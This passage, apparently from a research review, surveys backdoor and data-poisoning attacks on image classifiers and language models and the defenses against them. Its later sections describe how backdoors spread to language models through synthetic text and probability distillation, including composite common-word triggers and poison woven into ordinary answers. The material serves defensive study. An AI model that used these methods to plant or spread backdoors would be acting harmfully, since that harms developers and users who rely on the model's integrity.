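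Strip caught over 90% of triggered images in the SVHN model trained with FixMatch but failed on the other three models. Strip works only if the backdoor is strong enough to survive changes to the image. Anti-backdoor learning failed because strong augmentation keeps the loss high on both clean and poisoned unlabeled images, so the loss can't be used to identify the poisoned ones.

Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with four of these defenses, but Lee and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to between 0.3% and 8.9% in all 18 combinations of method and data set. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Fine-pruning failed in their tests too, but attention distillation kept the success rate below 9% except with UDA on SVHN, where it stayed at 90%.

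The amount of clean data might explain the disagreement. Shejwalkar and colleagues fine-tuned their FixMatch model on only 100 labeled CIFAR-10 images. Lee and colleagues describe their clean data in one place as 5% of the labeled data and in another as the labeled images used for training, so the amount is unclear. But Wang and colleagues used 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, and the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time after fine-tuning. The learning rate could matter as much, since Shejwalkar and colleagues found that stronger fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but also ruined clean accuracy. Until somebody varies these settings in one experiment, it is too early to say that fine-tuning doesn't work against this attack.

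### Cleaning the unlabeled images

Lee and colleagues propose a defense called UPure, which alters the unlabeled images before training without trying to identify the poisoned ones. It uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to fine. An animal's shape is mostly in the broad waves, while a closely repeated trigger is mostly in the fine ones. UPure adds random noise to the strengths of the finest waves and converts the result back into a picture. For a CIFAR-10 image, it changes a quarter of the 1,024 wave strengths in each color channel.

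This cut the attack success rate to below 2% in 17 of 18 combinations, and to zero in most of them. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, success fell from 97.5% to zero and clean accuracy from 92.8% to 91.1%. The exception was ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, where 29.6% of attacks still worked. ReMixMatch also lost the most accuracy, dropping from 72.6% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.9% to 81.7% on STL-10.

Noise worked better than erasing the fine waves or replacing them with those of another picture. Erasing them left an attack success rate of 0.7% with FixMatch, and replacing them lowered accuracy by 4 points. Lee and colleagues also compared UPure with a 2021 defense for semi-supervised learning that finds and disturbs the regions of a picture that most influence the model. That defense nearly eliminated the attack on FixMatch with SVHN and STL-10 images, but with CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded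 94.6% of the time.

A developer who uses UPure doesn't know whether the data are poisoned, so its effect on accuracy with clean data matters too. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 94% with FlexMatch to 78% with ReMixMatch. The more serious weakness is that UPure is built for triggers in the fine waves. It also stopped an almost invisible trigger of that kind, but an attacker who knew about the defense could try a coarser repeated pattern. Removing that pattern would disturb the waves that carry the objects' shapes.

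### Diluting the trigger

Wang and colleagues combine three measures in a defense they call Backdoor Invalidator. It first blurs the pictures slightly, which weakens fine patterns in much the same way as UPure. The second measure changes what the model learns from unlabeled images early in training. The model no longer trains on the answer "this is a bird", but on answers such as "this is not a frog" and "this is not a truck". It draws these at random, and class *j* becomes a "not" label with probability

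$$\sigma_t\,(1 - g_j(x))$$

where *g*ⱼ(*x*) is the probability the model currently gives that class, and σₜ is the share of unlabeled images for which its predictions agree on the lightly and strongly augmented copies. Suppose that share is 50% and the model thinks a picture is 70% likely to show a bird. It then trains on "not a bird" with a probability of 15%, and on "not a truck" with a probability of nearly 50% if it considers a truck very unlikely.

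The idea is that a trigger is easy to connect with one class but hard to connect with the exclusion of all the others. This is less clear-cut because the paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, the best classifier for the "not" labels is also the best one for ordinary labels. The protection therefore probably comes from slowing the early stage of training, when natural features and the trigger compete.

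In the later stage, the defense blends each confidently labeled unlabeled picture *x*ᵤ with a labeled picture *x*ₗ, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda' x_l + (1-\lambda')\,x_u, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda' y_l + (1-\lambda')\,\hat{y}_u$$

Since λ′ is at least one half, the human label gets at least as much weight as the pseudo-label. If a poisoned bird is blended with a horse, the trigger remains partly visible in a picture whose label is mostly "horse". Over many blends, the trigger appears with every class. This resembles the remedy that follows from logistic regression, which is to add correctly labeled frogs with the trigger to the training data. With blending, however, the developer doesn't need to know the trigger.

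The researchers tested each measure separately with FixMatch against the repeated pattern:

| Defense | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.8% | 71.1% |
| Blurring | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.2% | 59.4% |
| "Not" labels | 1.2% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Blending | 26.7% | 93.9% | 53.8% | 70.4% |
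| All three | 2.5% | 93.4% | 3.2% | 65.4% |

The "not" labels gave the best protection but reduced accuracy the most, while blending did the reverse. Blending protected less well on CIFAR-100, presumably because spreading the trigger over 100 classes leaves it much more strongly tied to the target class than to any other. Blurring needs careful adjustment. It also nearly stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 in tests by Lee and colleagues, but accuracy fell by 28 points.

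The full defense reduced the average success rate of the strongest attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%. Its main results on CIFAR-10 used 4,000 labeled images, but semi-supervised learning is most useful with far fewer. With only 40 labeled images, clean accuracy was 78% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on STL-10. The attack still rarely succeeded in either case, so scarce labels mainly lowered clean accuracy.

Heavier poisoning weakened the protection. When the attacker poisoned every CIFAR-100 image in the target class, which made up 1% of the training set, the repeated pattern still worked 21.3% of the time. The defense also assumes clean labeled data. If the labeled images are poisoned too, Wang and colleagues suggest combining it with supervised defenses. They found this difficult because there are usually too few labeled images for those defenses to identify the poison.

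## Can self-training help a model learn safely from poisoned data?

Self-training can protect a model when the poison depends on false labels. Ordinary dirty-label triggers failed against self-training classifiers because the classifiers labeled the frog images containing the trigger "frog" again. A developer whose labeled data may be poisoned can do this deliberately by deleting the labels of suspicious examples and keeping their images as unlabeled data. The model then gives those images new labels based on what it has learned from the rest of the data.

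The developer needs a way to choose which labels to delete, but it doesn't have to be exact. Deleting a clean image's label does little harm, because the model can usually infer it. Leaving false labels in place is worse, since a few dozen poisoned images can be enough to create a backdoor.

### Finding suspicious examples

A network often learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, because a trigger is easier to learn than an object's shape. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss during training. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in every case, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

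Removing every image with a low loss still doesn't work well. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and strong attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-backdoor learning therefore first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images. During the first 20 epochs, it reverses the training step for any image whose loss is below 0.5, which corresponds to a 61% probability for the supplied label. This keeps the loss of clean images near 0.5, while many poisoned images still fall below it. The developer then takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the model to get them wrong. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%.

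Learning speed is a weaker clue when there is less poison. In the logistic example, the model needed about 260 visits to poisoned images before it gave a frog with the trigger a 95% chance of being a bird. With 5,000 poisoned images, which is 10% of CIFAR-10, those visits take about a twentieth of an epoch. With the 75 images that Turner and colleagues found sufficient, they take three and a half epochs, and by then the network has also learned many clean images. Li and colleagues also saw the loss fall faster at higher poisoning rates.

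A second clue is the position of poisoned examples among the network's features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered a class that contains real birds and some triggered planes labeled "bird". Their pixels vary too much for simple statistics to separate the two groups. But a trained network amplifies anything that helps it predict the label, so the trigger produces a strong signal in the later layers. The developer computes the average feature list *R̄* of the class and the direction *v* in which its features vary most, then gives each image a score:

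$$\tau(x) = \big((R(x) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The images with the highest scores are the suspects. Tran and colleagues proved that this separates the groups reliably if their averages are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 1%, they must be more than 24σ apart, so again a small dose is harder to find.

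In their experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. After the researchers removed the suspected images and retrained, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. But the method removes one and a half times the assumed maximum number of poisoned images from every class. If that maximum is 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 are clean. Keeping the removed images as unlabeled data would avoid much of this waste.

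Spectral signatures are still used, for instance in *SCRUB-FL* (2026). *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code, where poisoning 1% of the data gave an attack success rate of 100%. Spectral signatures work better on some triggers than others. When Li and colleagues used them to pick out suspect examples, the method found most of the poison in two attacks but did poorly on four others, whose triggers were mostly complex patterns covering the whole image.

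### Learning the features without labels

Decoupled training, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, looks for suspects in a network that has never used the labels to learn its features. The researchers noticed that after ordinary training, triggered images form a group of their own in feature space. After self-supervised training on the same images, a triggered frog lies among the other frogs. The method has three stages:

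1. Delete all labels and train the network's feature layers with self-supervised learning. The researchers used SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning.
2. Freeze these layers, restore the labels and train only the last layers on them. Keep the labels of the half of the images with the lowest loss.
3. Delete the labels of the other half and train the whole network on both halves with MixMatch.

Decoupled training treats high-loss examples as suspect, unlike anti-backdoor learning, which flags those with low loss. In ordinary training, the network can use the trigger to fit the false label quickly, so the loss on poisoned examples drops early. In the second stage of decoupled training, the frozen features barely respond to the trigger, so a poisoned image of a frog labeled "bird" is hard to fit and has a high loss.

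The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The first three attacks use false labels and poison 5% of the training set. The label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues poisons 2.5% of it, which is a quarter of the target class.

| Attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, decoupled training | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 100% | 1.0% | 94.9% | 92.4% |
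| Faint overlaid picture | 98.3% | 1.7% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Slight warping of the image | 98.6% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% | 0.3% | 94.8% | 91.5% |

Most of the protection comes from the first stage. When Huang and colleagues used labels to learn the features but kept the other two stages, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. Presumably the features then contained the trigger, so the poisoned images had a low loss and kept their labels. With self-supervised features and no third stage, attacks succeeded 5% to 7% of the time, but clean accuracy was only about 82%. Self-training on the unlabeled half therefore mainly restored accuracy, though it also stopped most of the attacks that still succeeded.

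The researchers also tested the defense against an attacker who knows about it and designs a trigger to keep the poisoned images together even in self-supervised features. The attack worked 99.7% of the time without the defense and 1.0% of the time with it. The attacker calculated the trigger on one network, and the researchers suspect it had little effect on another that started from different random weights.

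Later tests were less favorable. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, tested decoupled training against six attacks on three data sets. Attack success was below 1% in 13 of the 18 combinations, about 10% in one, and practically 100% in the other four. Those four failures involved either the faint overlay or a trigger that differs from image to image. Gao and colleagues blame the second stage, which trains the last layers on all the labels, including the false ones. But this stage can plant a backdoor only if the frozen features respond to the trigger, so the first stage must also have failed to suppress that response. With the faint overlay on a subset of ImageNet, Gao and colleagues measured 100% attack success, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported 0.2%.

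### Starting from a few trusted images

Gao and colleagues propose a defense that never trains the final model on all the labels. It starts with ten images per class that the developer knows to be clean, and treats the entire training set as unlabeled. It then moves images into the labeled pool in three steps, recalculating both pools after every epoch:

1. For the first 60 epochs, the labeled pool grows slowly. Every five epochs, it takes in ten more images per class, always those whose original labels fit the current model best.
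2. For the next 30 epochs, it contains the half of the whole data set with the lowest loss.
3. For the last 30 epochs, the method also looks for clean images that are hard to classify.

The third step separates hard clean images from poisoned ones, since both have a high loss at this point. The method copies the model and trains the copy for one epoch on all the original labels. The loss on poisoned images drops almost to zero because the copy can use the trigger, while the loss on hard clean images falls much less. The method adds the images with the smallest drop to the labeled pool and discards the copy. Without this step, clean accuracy reached only about 80% in tests with 20% poisoning.

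These are averages over six attacks, with 5% of the training set poisoned, or a quarter of the target class for the label-consistent attack:

| Data set | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, adaptive splitting | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 1.1% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| German traffic signs | 99.9% | 0.1% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
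| ImageNet subset | 90.1% | 0.3% | 80.0% | 82.7% |

Adaptive splitting also took less than a quarter of the training time of decoupled training on CIFAR-10. Its weak point is its set of 100 trusted images. Up to three poisoned images in the set did no harm, but with four, the faint overlay succeeded 99.9% of the time and the label-consistent attack 98.9%. The label-consistent attack is more worrying because Turner and colleagues designed its images to pass human inspection, so a developer who picks trusted images by eye could include some of them. A developer can avoid this by taking the trusted images from a different, reliable source. With 100 ImageNet pictures in place of the CIFAR-10 ones and a short extra training stage, attack success stayed below 4%.

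### Training a second network to recognize the poison

In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train two networks side by side, without needing any trusted images. They deliberately let the first, the Victim, learn the backdoor.

After one epoch on all the data, the Victim is already confident about many poisoned images and unsure about most clean ones. When it is confident, it gives one class nearly all the probability, so its prediction has low entropy. From then on, it trains only on the low-entropy images, so it gets better at recognizing the trigger and learns little else. The second network, the Beneficiary, trains on the remaining images. An augmentation method blends the region of each image that most influences the network with the same region of another image, which tends to break up any trigger left in these images.

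For the last 100 epochs, the suspicious images return without their labels, and the Beneficiary gives them pseudo-labels. If it still has a trace of the backdoor, it may label a triggered frog "bird" and so strengthen the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the Victim's predicted probabilities *F*ᵥ(*x*) from the pseudo-label *ŷ*, and replace anything below zero with zero:

$$y' = \max\big(\hat y - F_v(x),\, 0\big)$$

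Suppose the Victim assigns a picture of a frog with the trigger a 98% probability of being a bird and a 1% probability of being a frog. If the Beneficiary labels it a bird, the weight of that label falls from 1 to 0.02, and the picture hardly affects training. If the Beneficiary labels it a frog, the correct label keeps a weight of 0.99.

The next table shows how attack success on CIFAR-10 changed as the researchers added each part. The poisoning rate was 10%. For the label-consistent attack, this probably means 10% of the target class, because 10% of the whole set would be every image in that class.

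| Defense | Small square | Faint overlay | Warping | Different trigger per image | Label-consistent | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 96.9% | 94.6% |
| Training only on unsuspicious images | 10.0% | 76.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 2.7% | 93.5% |
| Blending added | 0.4% | 1.4% | 25.2% | 50.0% | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Self-training on suspicious images added | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 28.8% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
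| Subtraction added for suspicious images | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 94.1% |
| Subtraction for all images | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 94.1% |

Filtering alone did little against three of the five attacks, because the poisoned images it missed were enough to plant the backdoor. Plain self-training then nearly eliminated the warping attack and weakened the attack that uses a different trigger for each image, as the model gave many poisoned images their true labels again. The success rates of the other three attacks rose by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to poisoned images that the model relabeled as the target class, although changes this small could also be due to chance. Self-training also recovered most of the accuracy lost to filtering and blending.

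These results support deleting suspicious labels but keeping the images, rather than deleting the images or continuing with ordinary supervised training. Ying and Wu (2023) make a similar argument in *DLP*. They expect supervised fine-tuning on filtered data to plant the backdoor again, because no filter catches all the poison, so they use semi-supervised fine-tuning instead.

Defenses that act during training appear to work well in the papers that introduced them, but comparisons between papers are unreliable. Li and colleagues reported that anti-backdoor learning cut the success of per-image triggers on CIFAR-10 to 18%, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 94%. The main tests also poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, which is more than 30 times the 75 that can plant a simple backdoor. Smaller doses are harder to find, so the defenses may work less well than reported against an attacker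 who uses fewer poisoned images. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that screening can also miss harmful examples in language models' training data.

### A guarantee from voting

The defenses above all assume that poisoned examples behave in some recognizable way. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, as long as there are few enough of them. The developer divides the training set into *k* separate parts and trains one model on each. The models then vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins. Each training example is assigned to a part based only on its own content. For images, the researchers add up the pixel values, divide by *k*, and use the remainder to choose the part. Adding or removing one example therefore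 changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 34 votes for "frog", 9 for "bird" and the rest for other classes. The worst a poisoned example can do is turn one "frog" vote into a "bird" vote, which cuts the lead by two. After twelve poisoned examples, "frog" still wins by 22 to 21, but a thirteenth could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result withstands

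$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, and the new version may land in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only six altered examples.

The guarantee extends to backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. The vote only ensures that a few poisoned examples can't change the answer to a triggered image, so if clean models already get that image wrong, the guaranteed answer is also wrong.

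The method greatly reduces accuracy because each model trains on so little data. With 50 parts, each model trains on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and classifies 56% of test images correctly, and together the models classify 70% correctly. For at least half of all test images, the combined classification is correct and guaranteed to stay correct if up to nine training examples are added or removed. That is well below the 75 poisoned images used in a practical attack. Splitting the data into more parts adds votes but makes each model less accurate, so with 250 parts the guarantee falls to five examples.

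Unlabeled data eases this conflict. In the semi-supervised version, each model gets the labels of only one part, but all the models can use every image in the training set. Levine and Feizi use SimCLR to learn features once from all the images, without labels, and then train a simple classifier on those features for each part. With 1,000 parts and only about 50 labels each, the individual models reach 76% accuracy, compared with 23% in the ordinary version.

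| Parts | Accuracy, ordinary version | Added or removed images withstood | Accuracy, semi-supervised version | Changed labels withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

The numbers of poisoned examples withstood apply to at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests why unlabeled data makes such a difference. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least *n* examples to classify an input correctly, then a learner trained on *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If this is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is close to the best possible defense, and the way to improve it is to use models that need fewer labeled examples.

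However, the larger guarantee covers only changed labels. It suits a developer who has collected trustworthy images and hired strangers to label them. If an attacker adds or alters even one image, that image can influence the features all the models share, and could in principle change every vote. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the backdoor attacks in this section, which all put a trigger into training images.

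### Poison that gets its label back

Deleting labels can't help when the model will assign the same labels again. In the attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues designed for unlabeled data, the images that contain the trigger show real horses. If a defender finds such images in a labeled data set and moves them to the unlabeled pool, self-training will label them as horses again, and the link between the trigger and the class will remain.

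Zhu and colleagues tested a similar clean-label attack, which lays a pattern of waves over correctly labeled pictures. Decoupled training, a defense based on self-training, cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 64.8% to 1.6%. On a subset of ImageNet, where the attacker used a stronger pattern, the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time without a defense and 98.5% with decoupled training, which also lowered the model's clean accuracy by 6 points.

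Their own method reduced the attack's success rate to 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and even less on the ImageNet subset. The subtraction step may explain this. If the Victim recognizes the waves and confidently predicts the target class, subtracting its prediction removes nearly all of the label, even though the label is correct. The Beneficiary then learns almost nothing from the picture, about the trigger or anything else. But this requires the Victim to learn the trigger early, so an attacker might get around it with a trigger that is slow to learn but still works by the end of training.

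An attacker could also exploit a defense that deletes labels. Carlini's chain of blended images works only if the model assigns the labels itself. Someone who can add labeled images could give the blends obviously wrong labels, so that the defense moves them to the unlabeled pool. The main adaptive attacks that Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues tried redesign the trigger instead, so their results provide little evidence about whether this attack would work.

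### Backdoors in self-supervised features

Decoupled training and the semi-supervised vote rely on features learned without labels, which an attacker can also poison. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a small colored square onto about 650 pictures of Rottweilers, which were half of that class and 0.5% of all the training images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained networks on the images without labels, then trained a simple classifier on each network's features with a small set of clean labeled images.

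With BYOL, one of the self-supervised methods tested, the resulting classifier labeled 966 of the 4,950 test pictures of other classes "Rottweiler" when they carried the square, a success rate of about 20% for the attack. A classifier built on clean features made that mistake 32 times. Accuracy on pictures without the square didn't fall.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the network is trained to give two altered copies of a picture similar features. A square that looks the same in both copies makes this easy, so the network learns to detect it. Because the square appears only on Rottweilers, the network learns to associate its features with theirs. Consistent with this, the attack failed when only one of the two copies showed the square. It also had little effect on two older self-supervised methods that don't compare altered copies, but their accuracy was only about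 20%, against 60% for BYOL.

This attacker has to know which pictures show Rottweilers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, removed that requirement. They use the features of a published self-supervised network to find a group of *M* images that resemble each other but not the rest. For each image, they add up its similarity to its *M* nearest neighbors and subtract its similarity to the next *M*. They then poison the image with the highest score and its neighbors. On the 100-class data, 99.7% of the images chosen this way belonged to a single class.

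With 0.6% of those images poisoned, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on SimCLR, compared with 1% when the attacker chose images at random. On CIFAR-10, with 6% poisoned, the success rates were 88% and 15%. The attacker can't choose which class the trigger will lead to, but can still use it to cause errors.

The result for random images helps explain when decoupled training is safe. A dirty-label attacker usually puts the trigger on pictures from many classes and relies on false labels to tie it to one class. Deleting the labels leaves a trigger on a random selection of pictures, which has little effect on SimCLR. An attacker who puts the trigger on pictures from one class is much more likely to get it into the features. Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used the same self-supervised method and about the same share of poison on CIFAR-10, so the choice of pictures probably explains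 much of the difference between their results.

Later training on clean labels removes only part of such a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole SimCLR network on clean labeled images, attack success fell from 88% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 25% on the ImageNet subset. Saha and colleagues report that distillation protects better. In distillation, a new network learns to reproduce the similarities that the poisoned network computes between images. The new network sees only clean images, so it is never trained to copy the response to the trigger. Distillation needs no labels, but it does require a set of unpoisoned images. Researchers are still developing new attacks on self-supervised learning, such as *DSBA* (2026).

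## Does a backdoor pass to a model trained on another model's outputs?

A backdoor usually doesn't pass to a student model that trains on a modest amount of text or images in which the trigger never appears. It passes much more easily if the student copies the teacher's probabilities, if the trigger is common, or if an attacker can add prompts that contain it. Saha and colleagues used distillation on clean images to protect against a backdoor, relying on the trigger being absent from those images. Developers now train many language models on text or probabilities from other models, and they can't easily tell whether a downloaded teacher is poisoned.

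### Text written by a poisoned model

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data that was 2% poisoned, then measured what share of its answers to ordinary queries contained the poison. They tested five backdoor attacks, each with three planted behaviors. The paper's text puts the share below 0.1%, but its tables show 0.12% to 0.45% for six of the 15 combinations. One attack without a trigger, which planted a false fact, reached 1.10%. All these shares are smaller than the 2% in the training data.

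The main reason is that ordinary queries rarely involve the trigger. Liang and colleagues searched 4.3 million queries from public collections for the topics that their attacks targeted, such as a particular politician. In four tests, the share of queries relevant to the targeted topic was 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00%.

Suppose that a share *t* of the queries contains the trigger. The poisoned model misbehaves on a share *a* of those queries and on a share *f* of the rest. The poisoned share of its answers is then

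$$t\,a + (1-t)\,f$$

If *t* is 0.24%, the backdoor always works (*a* = 100%) and the model never misbehaves without the trigger (*f* = 0), then 0.24% of the answers are poisoned. An attacker who poisons more of the model's training data can raise *a*, but only to 100%. The attacker can't change *t*, because the developer who generates the synthetic text chooses the queries. Liang and colleagues conclude that even a poisoning rate of 40% would not increase the risk. This holds only while *f* stays close to zero. A heavily poisoned model might start to misbehave without the trigger, although its users would then be more likely to notice.

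Although small, the 0.24% share in one of the four tests amounts to about 2,250 of 939,343 queries. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, so a large synthetic data set could contain enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor again if the trigger is a topic that people ask about. But if the trigger is a rare string of characters, ordinary queries won't contain it, however many there are. Poisoned answers to queries without the trigger don't help the attacker much, because they don't teach the new model to connect the behavior with the trigger.

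Poison does spread when the attacker places it inside ordinary answers instead of adding separate poisoned examples. The model then learns to insert the poison whatever the query is about. With the same 2% poisoning rate, Liang and colleagues found backdoor poison in 22% to 67% of the synthetic answers. The inserted text describes the trigger and the response to it, so the next model can learn the rule even if no query contains the trigger. Prose descriptions also worked well in *Agentic Backdoors*. Liang and colleagues report that attacks succeeded about as often on models trained on the synthetic text as on the poisoned models that generated it.

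This has two drawbacks for the attacker. The backdoor often becomes weaker in the first model. In one test, triggered refusals fell from 100% to 58%. Using half of the poison in the ordinary way brought the rate back to 100%, but the paper doesn't claim the same recovery in downstream models. The poison is also much easier to notice, since anyone who reads a few of the model's answers is likely to come across it. An automatic check for sudden changes in the text's predictability caught 87% of crudely inserted poison, while wrongly flagging 14% of clean examples. It caught only about 30% of the poison when another language model had smoothed the transitions.

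### Triggers that clean data already contain

A student can copy a backdoor from a teacher's responses to clean data if those data contain parts of the trigger. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, studied this with probability distillation. They first distilled six poisoned versions of Llama 2, whose backdoors made them answer harmful requests, each into a clean student on ordinary instructions. The trigger worked on the students at most 5.7% of the time. Five of the teachers' backdoors worked only 10% to 37% of the time, so there was little to pass on. But the sixth teacher's backdoor worked 93% of the time, and the trigger still worked on its student only 2% of the time.

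The usual triggers appeared in only about 1% of the instructions. De Muri and colleagues therefore built triggers from several common words that rarely occur together. When a prompt contains only one of these words, the teacher writes a normal answer, but the word slightly raises the probability of the planted behavior. The student copies this small shift in many contexts, and the shifts combine when all the words appear together. With these triggers, the attack's success rate on students reached about 60%.

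To test the explanation, the researchers removed every prompt that contained any of the trigger words, then put the prompts back a few at a time. The student's backdoor grew stronger as they did so, mostly because of prompts with exactly one trigger word. The attacker didn't need to know exactly which data the developer would use. A trigger chosen for one general data set often worked with another, since all were in English. But in the tests with French answers, triggers chosen for mathematics problems transferred poorly to other subjects.

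Some of the high success rates reflect general damage to the student. One Qwen student answered 63% of harmful requests with the trigger but also 45% without it. The trigger made a much larger difference when the planted behavior was answering in French. Three students, from different combinations of models, did so 50% to 69% of the time with the trigger and less than 4% of the time without it.

Image classifiers show the same difference between rare and common triggers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted four standard triggers in classifiers trained on ImageNet. The triggers worked on 96% to 100% of images in these teacher models, but on less than 1% in students distilled from them on clean images. The researchers then looked for patterns that many clean images already share, either in a small patch in one corner or in the coarse variations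 in brightness across the whole image. They gave the target label to the 3% to 5% of training images closest to such a pattern, without altering any pixels.

These backdoors worked on 95% to 99% of test images in the students. Any large collection of clean photographs contains the pattern, so the developer unknowingly shows the student how the teacher responds to it. When the researchers distilled on 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the target class, attack success fell to zero. The attack also requires control over the teacher's training, and relabeling so many images can make the teacher less accurate. With the corner pattern, one teacher's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 73.1%.

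### Copying text and copying probabilities

How much a student learns about its teacher also depends on whether it copies sampled text or probabilities. Let *q*(*v*) be the teacher's probability for token *v* at some position and *p*(*v*) the student's. Probability distillation lowers

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

while sequence distillation lowers −log *p*(*v*) for only the token *v* that the teacher happened to pick. If the text is a fair sample of the teacher's probabilities, the average of the second loss over many draws equals the first. Text therefore gives the student the same lesson with a lot of random noise.

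Sampling noise matters most for small differences. Suppose a backdoor raises the probability of some token from 1% to 1.2% in a certain context. The probabilities show the difference immediately. Detecting it in sampled text would take about 10,000 draws from the same context, enough to make the difference twice the typical random error.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two methods on the same kind of backdoor. They trained a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Each teacher had one student that started from the same base model as the teacher and one smaller student from the same family. The students trained on 3,000 answers to ordinary questions or on 3,000 number sequences, copying either the teacher's text or its probabilities. The four triggers were a made-up word,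 two arbitrary numbers, and a combination of common words like those De Muri and colleagues used.

The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. These are the averages for the four students:

| Training of the student | Refusals with the common-word trigger | Refusals with the three rare triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Text of number sequences | 1.1% | 2.5% |
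| Text of ordinary answers | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Probabilities on number sequences | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Probabilities on ordinary answers | 57.5% | 22.2% |

Almost none of the backdoor transferred to students trained on the teacher's text. Much more transferred when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary answers, up to 85.5% for one Gemma student with the common-word trigger. That trigger transferred better than the rare-word ones when students trained on ordinary answers, where the prompts contain such common words, but worse when they trained on number sequences.

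The students trained on probabilities never repeated the teacher's planted refusal word for word, so a search for that sentence would have missed the backdoor. Their refusals were worded differently, and Mansurov and colleagues used another language model to recognize them. In one group of 60 refusals, 14 gave the trigger as the reason, for instance by treating it as a typing error. A reviewer could easily mistake those for sensible handling of a faulty request.

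The rare triggers worked better here than in the tests by De Muri and colleagues. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary answers, the triggers produced refusals 6.5% to 46% of the time, depending on the student and trigger. (Mansurov and colleagues describe the earlier study as a test of sampled text, but it also used probabilities.) The planted behavior may explain the difference, because chat models can already refuse requests, whereas answering harmful ones goes against their safety training. Most of the teachers in the earlier study also had weaker backdoors.

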